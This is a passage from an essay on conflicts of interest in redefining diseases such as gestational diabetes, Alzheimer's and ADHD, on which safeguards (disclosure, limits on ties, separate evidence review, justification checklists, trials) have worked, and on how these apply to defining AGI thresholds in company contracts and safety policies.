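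In 2022 Caroline Crowther and colleagues published a New Zealand trial that gave 4,061 women the same one-step test but applied either the association's thresholds or higher ones, which isolated the effect of the thresholds. Under the lower thresholds 15.3% of women were diagnosed, compared with 6.1% under the higher ones. About 9% of babies in each group were large, 178 in the lower-threshold group and 181 in the other. Women in the lower-threshold group used more drugs and health services and were more likely to have labour induced.

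Crowther and colleagues also compared the women whose results fell between the two sets of thresholds, fewer than 200 in each group. Doctors treated these women in the lower-threshold group but not in the higher-threshold group. Only 6.2% of the treated women had large babies, compared with 18.0% of the untreated women. This is the best evidence for the lower thresholds, but it is hard to reconcile with the overall result. The difference amounts to about 20 fewer large babies, yet the whole lower-threshold group had only three fewer. Among the remaining women, whose care should have been much the same in both groups, the lower-threshold group must therefore have had about 17 more. Chance could have made the treatment look better than it is, or hidden a real benefit in the totals.

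Doctors can still defend either set of thresholds. Those who favour the lower ones can say that treating mild cases probably helps those women, while those who favour the higher ones can say that two trials of nearly 28,000 women found no overall improvement. The American Diabetes Association now accepts either method, and the World Health Organization adopted the association's thresholds in 2013, before either trial. The trials did not settle the argument, but they made it very hard to maintain, as people could in 2010, that doubling the number of diagnoses would visibly improve births across a population.

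### Alzheimer's disease without symptoms

For most of the 20th century, Alzheimer's disease meant a gradual loss of memory and other mental abilities, which doctors recognised by examining the patient and ruling out other causes. The disease leaves deposits of two proteins, amyloid and tau, in the brain. Doctors can now detect these with brain scans and tests of spinal fluid or blood. These measurements, called biomarkers, can become abnormal many years before symptoms appear.

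The definition of Alzheimer's disease changed in stages. *The 2024 NIA-AA biological definition of Alzheimer's disease* describes 2011 guidelines that still relied on symptoms, allowed biomarkers as supporting evidence, and introduced "preclinical" Alzheimer's disease for use in research. A 2018 framework defined the disease by its biology, also for research. In July 2023, according to *Alzheimer's disease*, a work group proposed using that definition in ordinary medical practice, so that a doctor could diagnose the disease in someone with no symptoms.

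The final criteria, published in 2024, kept the principle. Their lead author, Clifford Jack of the Mayo Clinic, argues in *Revised Criteria for Diagnosis and Staging of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) that the disease should be defined by what happens in the brain and that it begins when the deposits appear. Since 2018, regulators had approved the first drugs that remove amyloid, and researchers had developed blood tests, some of them excellent. An abnormal result on any one of a set of "core" biomarkers is now enough for a diagnosis. The core biomarkers listed in *Guidelines for the use and interpretation of Alzheimer's disease biomarkers*, from Brazil, include amyloid scans and measurements of amyloid and certain forms of tau in blood or spinal fluid.

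Jack's two reasons are both new evidence and commercial events. A definition based on biomarkers creates patients for the companies that sell the tests, and possibly for those that sell the drugs. At least five of the 20 authors worked for drug companies, among them Denali, Novartis and Takeda, and others had research or consulting links. The US National Institute on Aging and the Alzheimer's Association, a charity, had convened the earlier groups together, but the association alone sponsored this one. None of this shows that the companies wanted or obtained particular wording. The idea of defining the disease by its biology predates the drugs' approval, and many of its strongest supporters are academics.

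#### Objections and reply

The International Working Group, a separate body of Alzheimer's specialists, rejects the central change. It would call a person with abnormal biomarkers and normal thinking "at risk", and diagnose the disease only when symptoms appear too. According to *From clinical judgment to biology* (2026), the group objects because many people with abnormal biomarkers never develop symptoms, and because results vary with the marker and the laboratory.

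Roughly 10% of people with normal thinking have amyloid deposits at age 50, and more than 40% do at 90. Suppose 300 of 1,000 healthy 75-year-olds have deposits, and 100 of those 300 develop dementia before they die. The 2024 criteria would let doctors diagnose Alzheimer's in all 300, so 200 people would live with a feared diagnosis but never develop dementia.

Positive results are also more often wrong in people without symptoms, because fewer of them have amyloid. Suppose a blood test is right 90% of the time in people with and without amyloid. In a memory clinic where 600 of 1,000 patients have amyloid, the test gives 540 correct positives and 40 false ones, so 7% of the positives are wrong. Among 1,000 healthy 60-year-olds, of whom 150 have amyloid, it gives 135 correct positives and 85 false ones, so 39% are wrong.

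The American Geriatrics Society, which represents doctors who care for older people, called the draft premature for ordinary practice. It warned of overdiagnosis in patients who often have several other illnesses, and of treatment with drugs that can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. It also criticised panel members' financial ties.

The work group changed its draft slightly in October 2023 and stated in the final version that the criteria were not "specific clinical practice guidelines". It also advised against routinely testing people without symptoms, and compared Alzheimer's with other diseases that doctors diagnose before a patient feels ill, such as type 2 diabetes. This reply answers the practical objection better than the conceptual one. If doctors follow the advice, few healthy people will get the diagnosis. But once people without symptoms meet the definition of a disease,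 test makers, insurers and worried patients can use that definition in ways the work group advised against.

So far, regulators and the Alzheimer's Association itself have been more cautious than the definition. In May 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration cleared the first blood test for Alzheimer's for people who already had symptoms. The association's own advice on blood tests that year was for specialists seeing patients with memory or thinking problems. In one early trial, more than 1,100 people with amyloid deposits but no symptoms received either the amyloid drug solanezumab or a placebo, and after four and a half years the drug had not slowed their decline. Solanezumab does not clear deposits as the newer drugs do, so the trial did not settle whether earlier treatment could work.

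In June 2026, Terman's *Biomarkers, diagnosis, and the meaning of disease* still treated the two definitions as rival frameworks. *From clinical judgment to biology* found both debatable but preferred the International Working Group's position for everyday practice.

### Ties, trials and outcomes

A definition can widen without financial ties. The 2017 blood-pressure committee reported none, and its new definition added nearly 14% of American adults to those counted as having high blood pressure. Ties also do not always lead to a wider definition, since the panel on anaemia in kidney disease narrowed its definition although nearly all its members had ties. Ties may still have an effect, just as smoking causes most lung cancers even though many smokers never get the disease and some non-smokers do. But these examples show that a list of payments is not enough to judge whether a change was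 justified.

Intellectual commitment may be the harder influence to control, because the people who know most about a proposal have often built their careers on it. The NIH kept such people off its 2013 panel, which rejected the proposed change. The heart associations' committee, which adopted a new threshold, included leaders of SPRINT, the trial its guideline relied on. Two panels are too few to show that excluding these people affects the decision, and the NIH panel also had less evidence. Still, it asked for proof that the new label would help, and it correctly concluded that nobody had it.

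Trials of the threshold itself are the strongest check available, because their results don't depend on anyone's motives. Hillier's team could compare what happened to the babies of two groups of women under two sets of rules without knowing why the international association had chosen 1.75. For such a trial to work, the outcome must come soon enough to measure, which takes months in pregnancy and decades in Alzheimer's disease. People must also agree on which outcome matters, and in pregnancy nearly everyone wants a safe birth.

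AGI meets neither condition yet, and its definitions divide in much the same way as those of Alzheimer's disease. Scoring a system's mental abilities, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, resembles measuring a biomarker, while the Charter's work criterion is closer to checking a patient for symptoms. Better measurement won't settle which definition to use.

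## Which safeguards have limited interested redefinition

Medical panels rarely test a threshold in a trial, so the main safeguards are rules about who may set one and what reasons they must give. Researchers have often checked whether panels follow these rules, but seldom whether the rules change what panels decide. Hardly any studies show that a rule stopped a panel from widening a definition.

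### How much financial ties seem to matter

Limits on ties are useful only if ties affect decisions. In *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020) reviewed 21 studies that compared documents written by people with and without conflicts of interest. The documents included clinical guidelines, reports from committees that advise drug regulators, opinion pieces, and narrative reviews, in which experts summarise the research in their field. The team divided the rate at which documents with financial conflicts favoured a drug or device by the rate for documents without them, so a ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

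| Type of document | Documents compared | Ratio | Plausible range (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four types | All of the above | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

If 50 of every 100 guidelines by authors without ties recommended a drug, a ratio of 1.26 would mean that 63 of every 100 by authors with ties did. The plausible range is about 47 to 85, so the evidence on guidelines alone is compatible with no effect. Only the combined range excludes a ratio of 1, and the team had not planned that calculation in advance.

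In 15 of the 21 studies, the documents could also have differed in ways unrelated to money. If specialists with financial ties mostly wrote about a new drug that works well, and those without ties wrote about an old one that doesn't, the first group would recommend its drug more often even if everyone were impartial.

Nejstgaard and colleagues counted recommendations of products, not changes to disease definitions, so their review is only indirect evidence about thresholds. The one study they found of professional interests covered just 12 guidelines. Guidelines with radiologists among the authors were 2.1 times as likely to recommend routine breast cancer screening, but the confidence interval was wide, from 0.92 to 4.77.

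Financial ties therefore probably bias recommendations, but by an uncertain amount. The research network Cochrane's version of the review, *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports*, advises patients and doctors to rely mainly on guidelines whose authors have no financial conflicts. This is easy for a reader who has two guidelines to choose from, but an organisation assembling a panel without financial conflicts may have to exclude some of the people who know the subject best.

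### Disclosure

The lightest safeguard is to have panel members declare their ties, so that readers can take them into account. It used to depend entirely on what members chose to declare. The Danish study *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* found a conflict-of-interest statement in one of 45 guidelines, although 53% of the 254 authors had conflicts.

In the United States, researchers can now check declarations of financial interests against the Open Payments database, where drug and device makers must publish payments of more than $10 to doctors and teaching hospitals (*Tip of the Iceberg?*). Nguyen, Joly-Chevrier and colleagues (2023) did this in *Financial Disclosures Reported by Industry Among Authors* for 149 doctors who had written American eye-care guidelines and declared none. The database listed payments to 81 of them.

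Other specialties disclose ties more fully. *Evaluation of Financial Conflicts of Interest and Quality of Evidence* found that only one author of the American Diabetes Association's 2021 guideline failed to report a tie. But that check covered only the year before publication, when 32% of the authors had ties. More than half had ties over three years. Under a one-year rule, a doctor who stops consulting for a company 13 months before a guideline appears doesn't have to declare that work.

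Disclosure doesn't seem to have made financial ties to industry less common. *Industry relationships among authors of U.S. Clinical Practice Guidelines in cardiology* found no change between 2014 and 2020 in how many authors received payments or in the median amount, although the payments were public. In psychiatry, Cosgrove and Krimsky found that the share of the diagnostic manual's task force with such ties rose after disclosure became mandatory.

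Disclosure could make advice worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, volunteers estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was high, and they inflated their advice further when they had to disclose this. The volunteers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for the inflation. *Does Conflict of Interest Disclosure Worsen Bias?* (2012), an editorial in *PLoS Medicine*, raised the same worry about the psychiatrists' manual. A game with coins is weak evidence about expert panels, but no comparable study seems to show that disclosure makes a panel more cautious.

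Open Payments has been most useful to outsiders. Without it, nobody could have shown that the eye doctors' declarations were incomplete.

### Limits on ties

In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the American government on health, published standards for trustworthy medical guidelines. Under the standards, candidates for a guideline panel should declare their interests in writing before selection, discuss them with the group and explain how they might affect the work. Members should sell their investments in affected companies, leave those companies' advisory boards and stop taking part in their marketing. Whenever possible, nobody on the panel should have a conflict of interest. Otherwise, members with conflicts should be a minority, and the chair should not be one of them.

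The Guidelines International Network, an association of organisations that write guidelines, added nine principles in 2015 and was stricter about who should decide on recommendations. Under its principles, experts with conflicts may join the discussion, but nobody with a direct financial conflict should help decide the direction or strength of a recommendation. An oversight committee should enforce the rules.

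*Analysis of conflict of interest policies among organizations producing clinical practice guidelines* (Brems, Davis and Clayton, 2021) examined 46 organisations that had each published at least five guidelines in 2018 and 2019. It found public conflict-of-interest policies for 36 and compared them with seven of the 2011 standards. Nearly all the policies required disclosure, but only six required members to give up financial interests, and only one met all seven standards.

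Many organisations also broke their own rules. Brems and colleagues checked five guidelines from each. Of the 16 organisations that limited members with conflicts to a minority, 12 exceeded the limit at least once, and 10 of the 15 that barred chairs from having conflicts had a chair with one. These counts rely on what authors declared, so the true numbers are probably higher. An earlier survey, *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines*, found that 25 of 41 organisations broke their own majority rule.

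A panel can also obey a limit on members with ties and still leave them with most of their influence. Suppose ten members of a 21-member panel have ties and all want a lower threshold. They need only one more vote for a majority. If members with ties can't vote, the proposal needs six of the other 11. The minority rule also ignores the size of payments. A panel of 20 would meet it if two members each received $500,000, but fail it if 11 each received a $50 dinner.

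The American heart associations have kept to their limit of 50% and bar members from voting on products made by companies they have ties to. In the cardiology study, about 40% of authors had received payments, but fewer than 10% of authors received more than 80% of the money. Guideline authors received an average of $29,107, compared with about $6,500 for cardiologists in general. The study suggests restricting the few who receive the most.

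The American Psychiatric Association capped DSM-5 panel members' income from industry at $10,000 a year and their industry shareholdings at $50,000. Cosgrove and Krimsky called these limits high and arbitrary. They wanted a task force with no industry ties, a ban on anyone who had given paid talks for drug companies, and a presumption against ties on the other panels. If no independent expert was available, they would let one with ties advise but not decide.

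There is little later evidence that the cap worked. According to Prescrire's *DSM*, Davis and colleagues found payments to 53 of the 86 American doctors on the panels that revised the manual for 2022, and to two of the six on the task force that made the final decisions. Two in six is a lower share than the previous task force's 69%, but the group is tiny and the two studies measured ties differently.

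Allen Frances, who led the task force for the DSM's fourth edition, thinks that limits on financial ties miss the bigger problem. He told MDedge's *DSM-5-TR Panel Members Received $14M in Undisclosed Industry Funding* that specialists with an intense interest in a diagnosis "will always be on the side of expanding" it. "Always" is too strong, since some specialist panels narrow definitions, but the 2017 blood-pressure committee fits his view because it widened a definition without reporting any industry ties.

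### Separating evidence from decisions

Some organisations have one group review the evidence and a separate group vote on the decision, so the people voting can't choose which studies to read.

At the NIH's consensus conferences, which began in 1977, a research centre prepared a review, experts on each side presented their case, and a panel with no financial stake and no public position on the question wrote the conclusions. The 2013 conference on diabetes in pregnancy is the best-documented case of such a panel refusing to widen a definition. The American Diabetes Association had accepted the same wider definition two years earlier on much the same evidence, so this is the nearest thing to a direct comparison. One pair of decisions can't show that the NIH's method made the difference. The NIH closed the programme soon afterwards.

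The US Preventive Services Task Force, a group of 16 volunteers, judges whether services such as screening tests do more good than harm for people without symptoms. Separate research centres review the evidence. The task force's grades determine which services most American insurers must cover without charging patients, so a company that sells a test has a lot to gain from a good grade.

The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force has narrowed a threshold against the wishes of radiologists. In 2009 it raised the starting age for routine mammograms from 40 to 50 and left women in their forties to decide with their doctors. Congress then wrote into the 2010 health law that insurers should follow the earlier recommendation, so the new threshold never governed coverage. The task force moved the starting age back to 40 in 2024.

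Recent events suggest that this safeguard depends heavily on who appoints the panel. In 2025 the Supreme Court affirmed the health secretary's authority over the task force. The secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed its chair and vice chair in May 2026 and named eight new members in September, according to Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members* (2026). Citing records obtained by The New York Times, The Cancer Letter's *Four of eight new USPSTF members allowed to keep financial conflicts* (2026) reports that four of the eight received waivers that let them keep financial conflicts of interest.

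The panel met on 19 and 20 November, its first meeting to take up recommendations since March 2025. *Kennedy & crew's chaos, conflicts of interest, mixed messages* (Schwitzer, 2026) quotes the newspaper's account that three of the members with waivers had to withdraw from a discussion of cervical cancer screening because of their conflicts, and that the panel spent the second morning listening to outside experts who also had conflicts.

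Some safeguards still worked. The recusal rule kept those three members out of the discussion. AcademyHealth, an organisation for health researchers, thought the members had asked the right questions about an independent review of lifestyle counselling, which openly reported that the counselling had small effects. But in *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026), AcademyHealth also warned that decisions made outside the meeting, from edits to staffing, mattered just as much.

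Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses committees of health professionals, patients and carers, and staff prepare the evidence for them. A member who declares an interest may only have it recorded or may have to leave the committee's work altogether. *Brief report of a pilot test of an audit tool* (Edmondson, Patrick and colleagues, 2025) covers the 48 members of the panel that wrote NICE's COVID-19 treatment guideline. They had declared 126 interests, and the audit found another 280.

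Most of the undeclared interests were harmless. NICE staff judged 75 relevant and ten serious enough to raise questions. Seven would have excluded the member from decisions, all for academic work, a category that includes research used in the guideline. A researcher who votes on a guideline based on their own trial removes the separation between producing evidence and judging it. NICE has since required members to declare all relevant paid employment, but that alone would not have caught those seven. The auditors had all worked for NICE or advised it, and the guideline was an emergency project, so the figures may not be typical.

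### Requiring a case for change

The 2017 checklist by Doust and colleagues addresses the reasons for changing a disease definition rather than who changes it. A group of 13 people, including members from the World Health Organization and the Guidelines International Network, identified 12 possible issues from the literature and reduced them to eight questions that a panel should answer before changing a definition.

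The most thorough published use of the checklist examined a decision that a panel had already made. *A review of changes to the attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder age of onset* (Sanders, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) applied it to DSM-5's definition of ADHD. The old definition required some symptoms to have caused impairment before the age of 7. The new one requires several symptoms before 12, but they need not have caused impairment by then.

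| Checklist item | What the DSM-5 panel had |
|---|---|
| Difference between the old and new definitions | A higher age limit, and no need for early impairment |
| Number of people affected | One study of twins, which tested only the age limit |
| What prompted the change | Criticism that the age of 7 was arbitrary |
| How well the new definition predicts outcomes | 11 studies with mixed results, none about the people newly included |
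| Precision and accuracy | Three studies of how consistently people dated the first symptoms, none of whether doctors would agree on a diagnosis |
| Benefit to the people added | Two drug studies without control groups |
| Harm to the people added | Side effects from one drug study, and nothing on harm from the diagnosis itself |
| Balance of benefit and harm | Too little evidence to work it out |

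The panel had expected the number of diagnoses to barely rise because, in the twin study, 66 of 2,322 British twins met the criteria with symptoms before age 7 and only two more with symptoms between 7 and 12. But nobody had estimated the effect of dropping the impairment rule. The panel's literature review, a two-page paper with an online table, failed 11 of the 13 quality criteria that applied to it. The American Psychiatric Association had also taken the main document explaining the change off its website.

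Two of the four researchers, Doust and Paul Glasziou, had helped write the checklist, so they were partly testing their own work. But the lack of evidence is on record, and other researchers can check it. The old limit of 7 also had little evidence behind it, so weak support for 12 doesn't mean the panel should have kept 7.

Doust and colleagues illustrated the checklist with diabetes in pregnancy and asked other groups to pilot and validate it. *How Will Patients Benefit From Redefining Obesity?* (2017), a blog post, applied the checklist's question about benefits to obesity. *How to rein in the widening disease definitions*, in The Conversation, described testing the checklist with expert panels as the next step. No panel appears to have published a completed checklist before changing a definition, so nobody knows whether answering the questions would change a panel's mind.

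The history of Alzheimer's disease suggests that panels often skip even the easy questions. *Changing definitions of disease* (van der Molen, Boenink and colleagues, 2025) compared ten versions of the diagnostic criteria published between 1984 and 2024. Panels had revised them nine times since 2007, never more than three years apart. The 2016 version stated no aim, and the panels rarely examined how earlier criteria had affected patients or research. Except for the International Working Group's 2021 and 2024 versions, the revisions kept making the diagnosis easier to reach.

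Panels can defend their frequent revisions of the Alzheimer's criteria as a way to keep up with quickly improving tests. But van der Molen and colleagues propose that a panel should first name the problem it wants to solve and evaluate the previous criteria. Neither step requires a new trial. A panel determined to widen a definition could still complete both, but it would leave a record that others could dispute.

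### Where the comparison with AGI breaks down

Nobody can run the equivalent of the pregnancy trials for AGI, because people haven't agreed on an outcome to count. Narrower safety thresholds are easier to test, so outcome studies could work for some of them. If a company rates a model as critically dangerous in cybersecurity, for example, researchers can check whether models with that rating find serious flaws that lower-rated ones miss.

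There are also very few AGI decisions to study. In medicine, more than 1,400 documents were enough to suggest that conflicts of interest matter, but left the size of the effect uncertain. Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their AGI clause three times, and no panel appears to have ruled on it. A statistical study could not detect bias in an AGI panel from one or two rulings. Unlike the committees on credit default swaps, an AGI panel would therefore need strict rules before its first case.

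Medicine also has a shortage of experts without ties, but the problem is probably worse in AI. The people who know an unreleased model best work for the company that built it. Many other experts work for its rivals, own shares in AI companies or rely on those companies for access and computing. Some have also staked their reputations on AGI being near or far away.

The Guidelines International Network's solution would work here. Company researchers could give evidence and answer questions, and people without ties to the company could vote. The voters wouldn't all need to be AI specialists, because the Charter's test concerns work, which labour economists, employers and experienced workers also understand. Similarly, members of the NIH's panels didn't need to have run the trials they were judging.

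The hardest difference from medicine to get around is that the parties to a contract can delete the threshold, as Microsoft and OpenAI in effect did for their payments six months after announcing an expert panel. Strict rules for a panel don't help if both parties can agree to do without it. A drug company may influence a blood-pressure threshold, but it can't remove the threshold by agreement with one customer.

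Statutes limit interested redefinition better than private contracts do. An AI company can lobby the legislature to change California's compute threshold, but cannot remove it by private agreement. Companies can rewrite their own safety policies, but they have to publish the new versions, and outsiders have compared them line by line. Safeguards borrowed from medicine are weakest in contracts between two private companies, because outsiders have no right to see the terms or object to a change.

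### What carries over

Most published proposals for judging AGI are about how to measure it. Google DeepMind's levels and the ten-ability test by Hendrycks and colleagues both describe what a system must do, but not who should apply the test or what interests those people may have. Aguilera Briones's audit, which looks at the people behind a criterion, is closer to the medical safeguards, but it is not binding unless a company, regulator or court adopts it.

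The requirement to justify a change carries over best, because it needs no patient outcomes and works even for a single decision. Microsoft and OpenAI could have answered several of the checklist's questions about the profit test they reportedly adopted in 2023, such as what the old and new definitions were and what prompted the change, which was apparently a $10 billion investment. They would have struggled to argue that profit predicts general ability, since a system could earn $100 billion by being cheap and popular. To answer the questions about harm, they would have had to consider the public, whose interest the original clause was supposed to protect.

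OpenAI's 2023 safety framework had a similar rule, but the company promised to share the written cases only internally. Publishing such cases, with redactions where a threshold concerns weapons or hacking, would be a modest change and need no new science.

The separation of evidence from decisions partly carries over from medicine to AGI. METR and other outside evaluators now examine some of the evidence at Anthropic and OpenAI, but the companies still decide. An AGI version of Open Payments would need a law and would have to cover shares, grants and free computing as well as fees.

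| Safeguard | Strength of the medical evidence | Nearest equivalent for AGI thresholds | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, checked against companies' records | Good at exposing undeclared ties; no good evidence that it changes decisions | Conflict-of-interest disclosures by OpenAI's outside assessors | A public record of payments, shares and computing given to the people who judge |
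| Limits on ties | Indirect: ties go with somewhat more favourable recommendations, and many organisations break their own limits | The "independent" AGI panel announced in 2025 | Published members, a definition of independence, and a vote restricted to people without ties |
| Separate evidence review and decision | Suggestive: a few refusals or narrowings, with no controlled comparison | Outside evaluators at AI companies | A decision-maker outside the company whose threshold it is |
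| Published case for change | Untested in advance; useful for exposing gaps afterwards | Change logs in safety policies, and Aguilera Briones's audit | A duty to publish the reasons, the evidence and the effects on outsiders |
| Trials of the threshold itself | Strong where outcomes are quick and agreed, as in pregnancy | None for AGI; possible for some safety thresholds | An agreed outcome and enough cases to compare |
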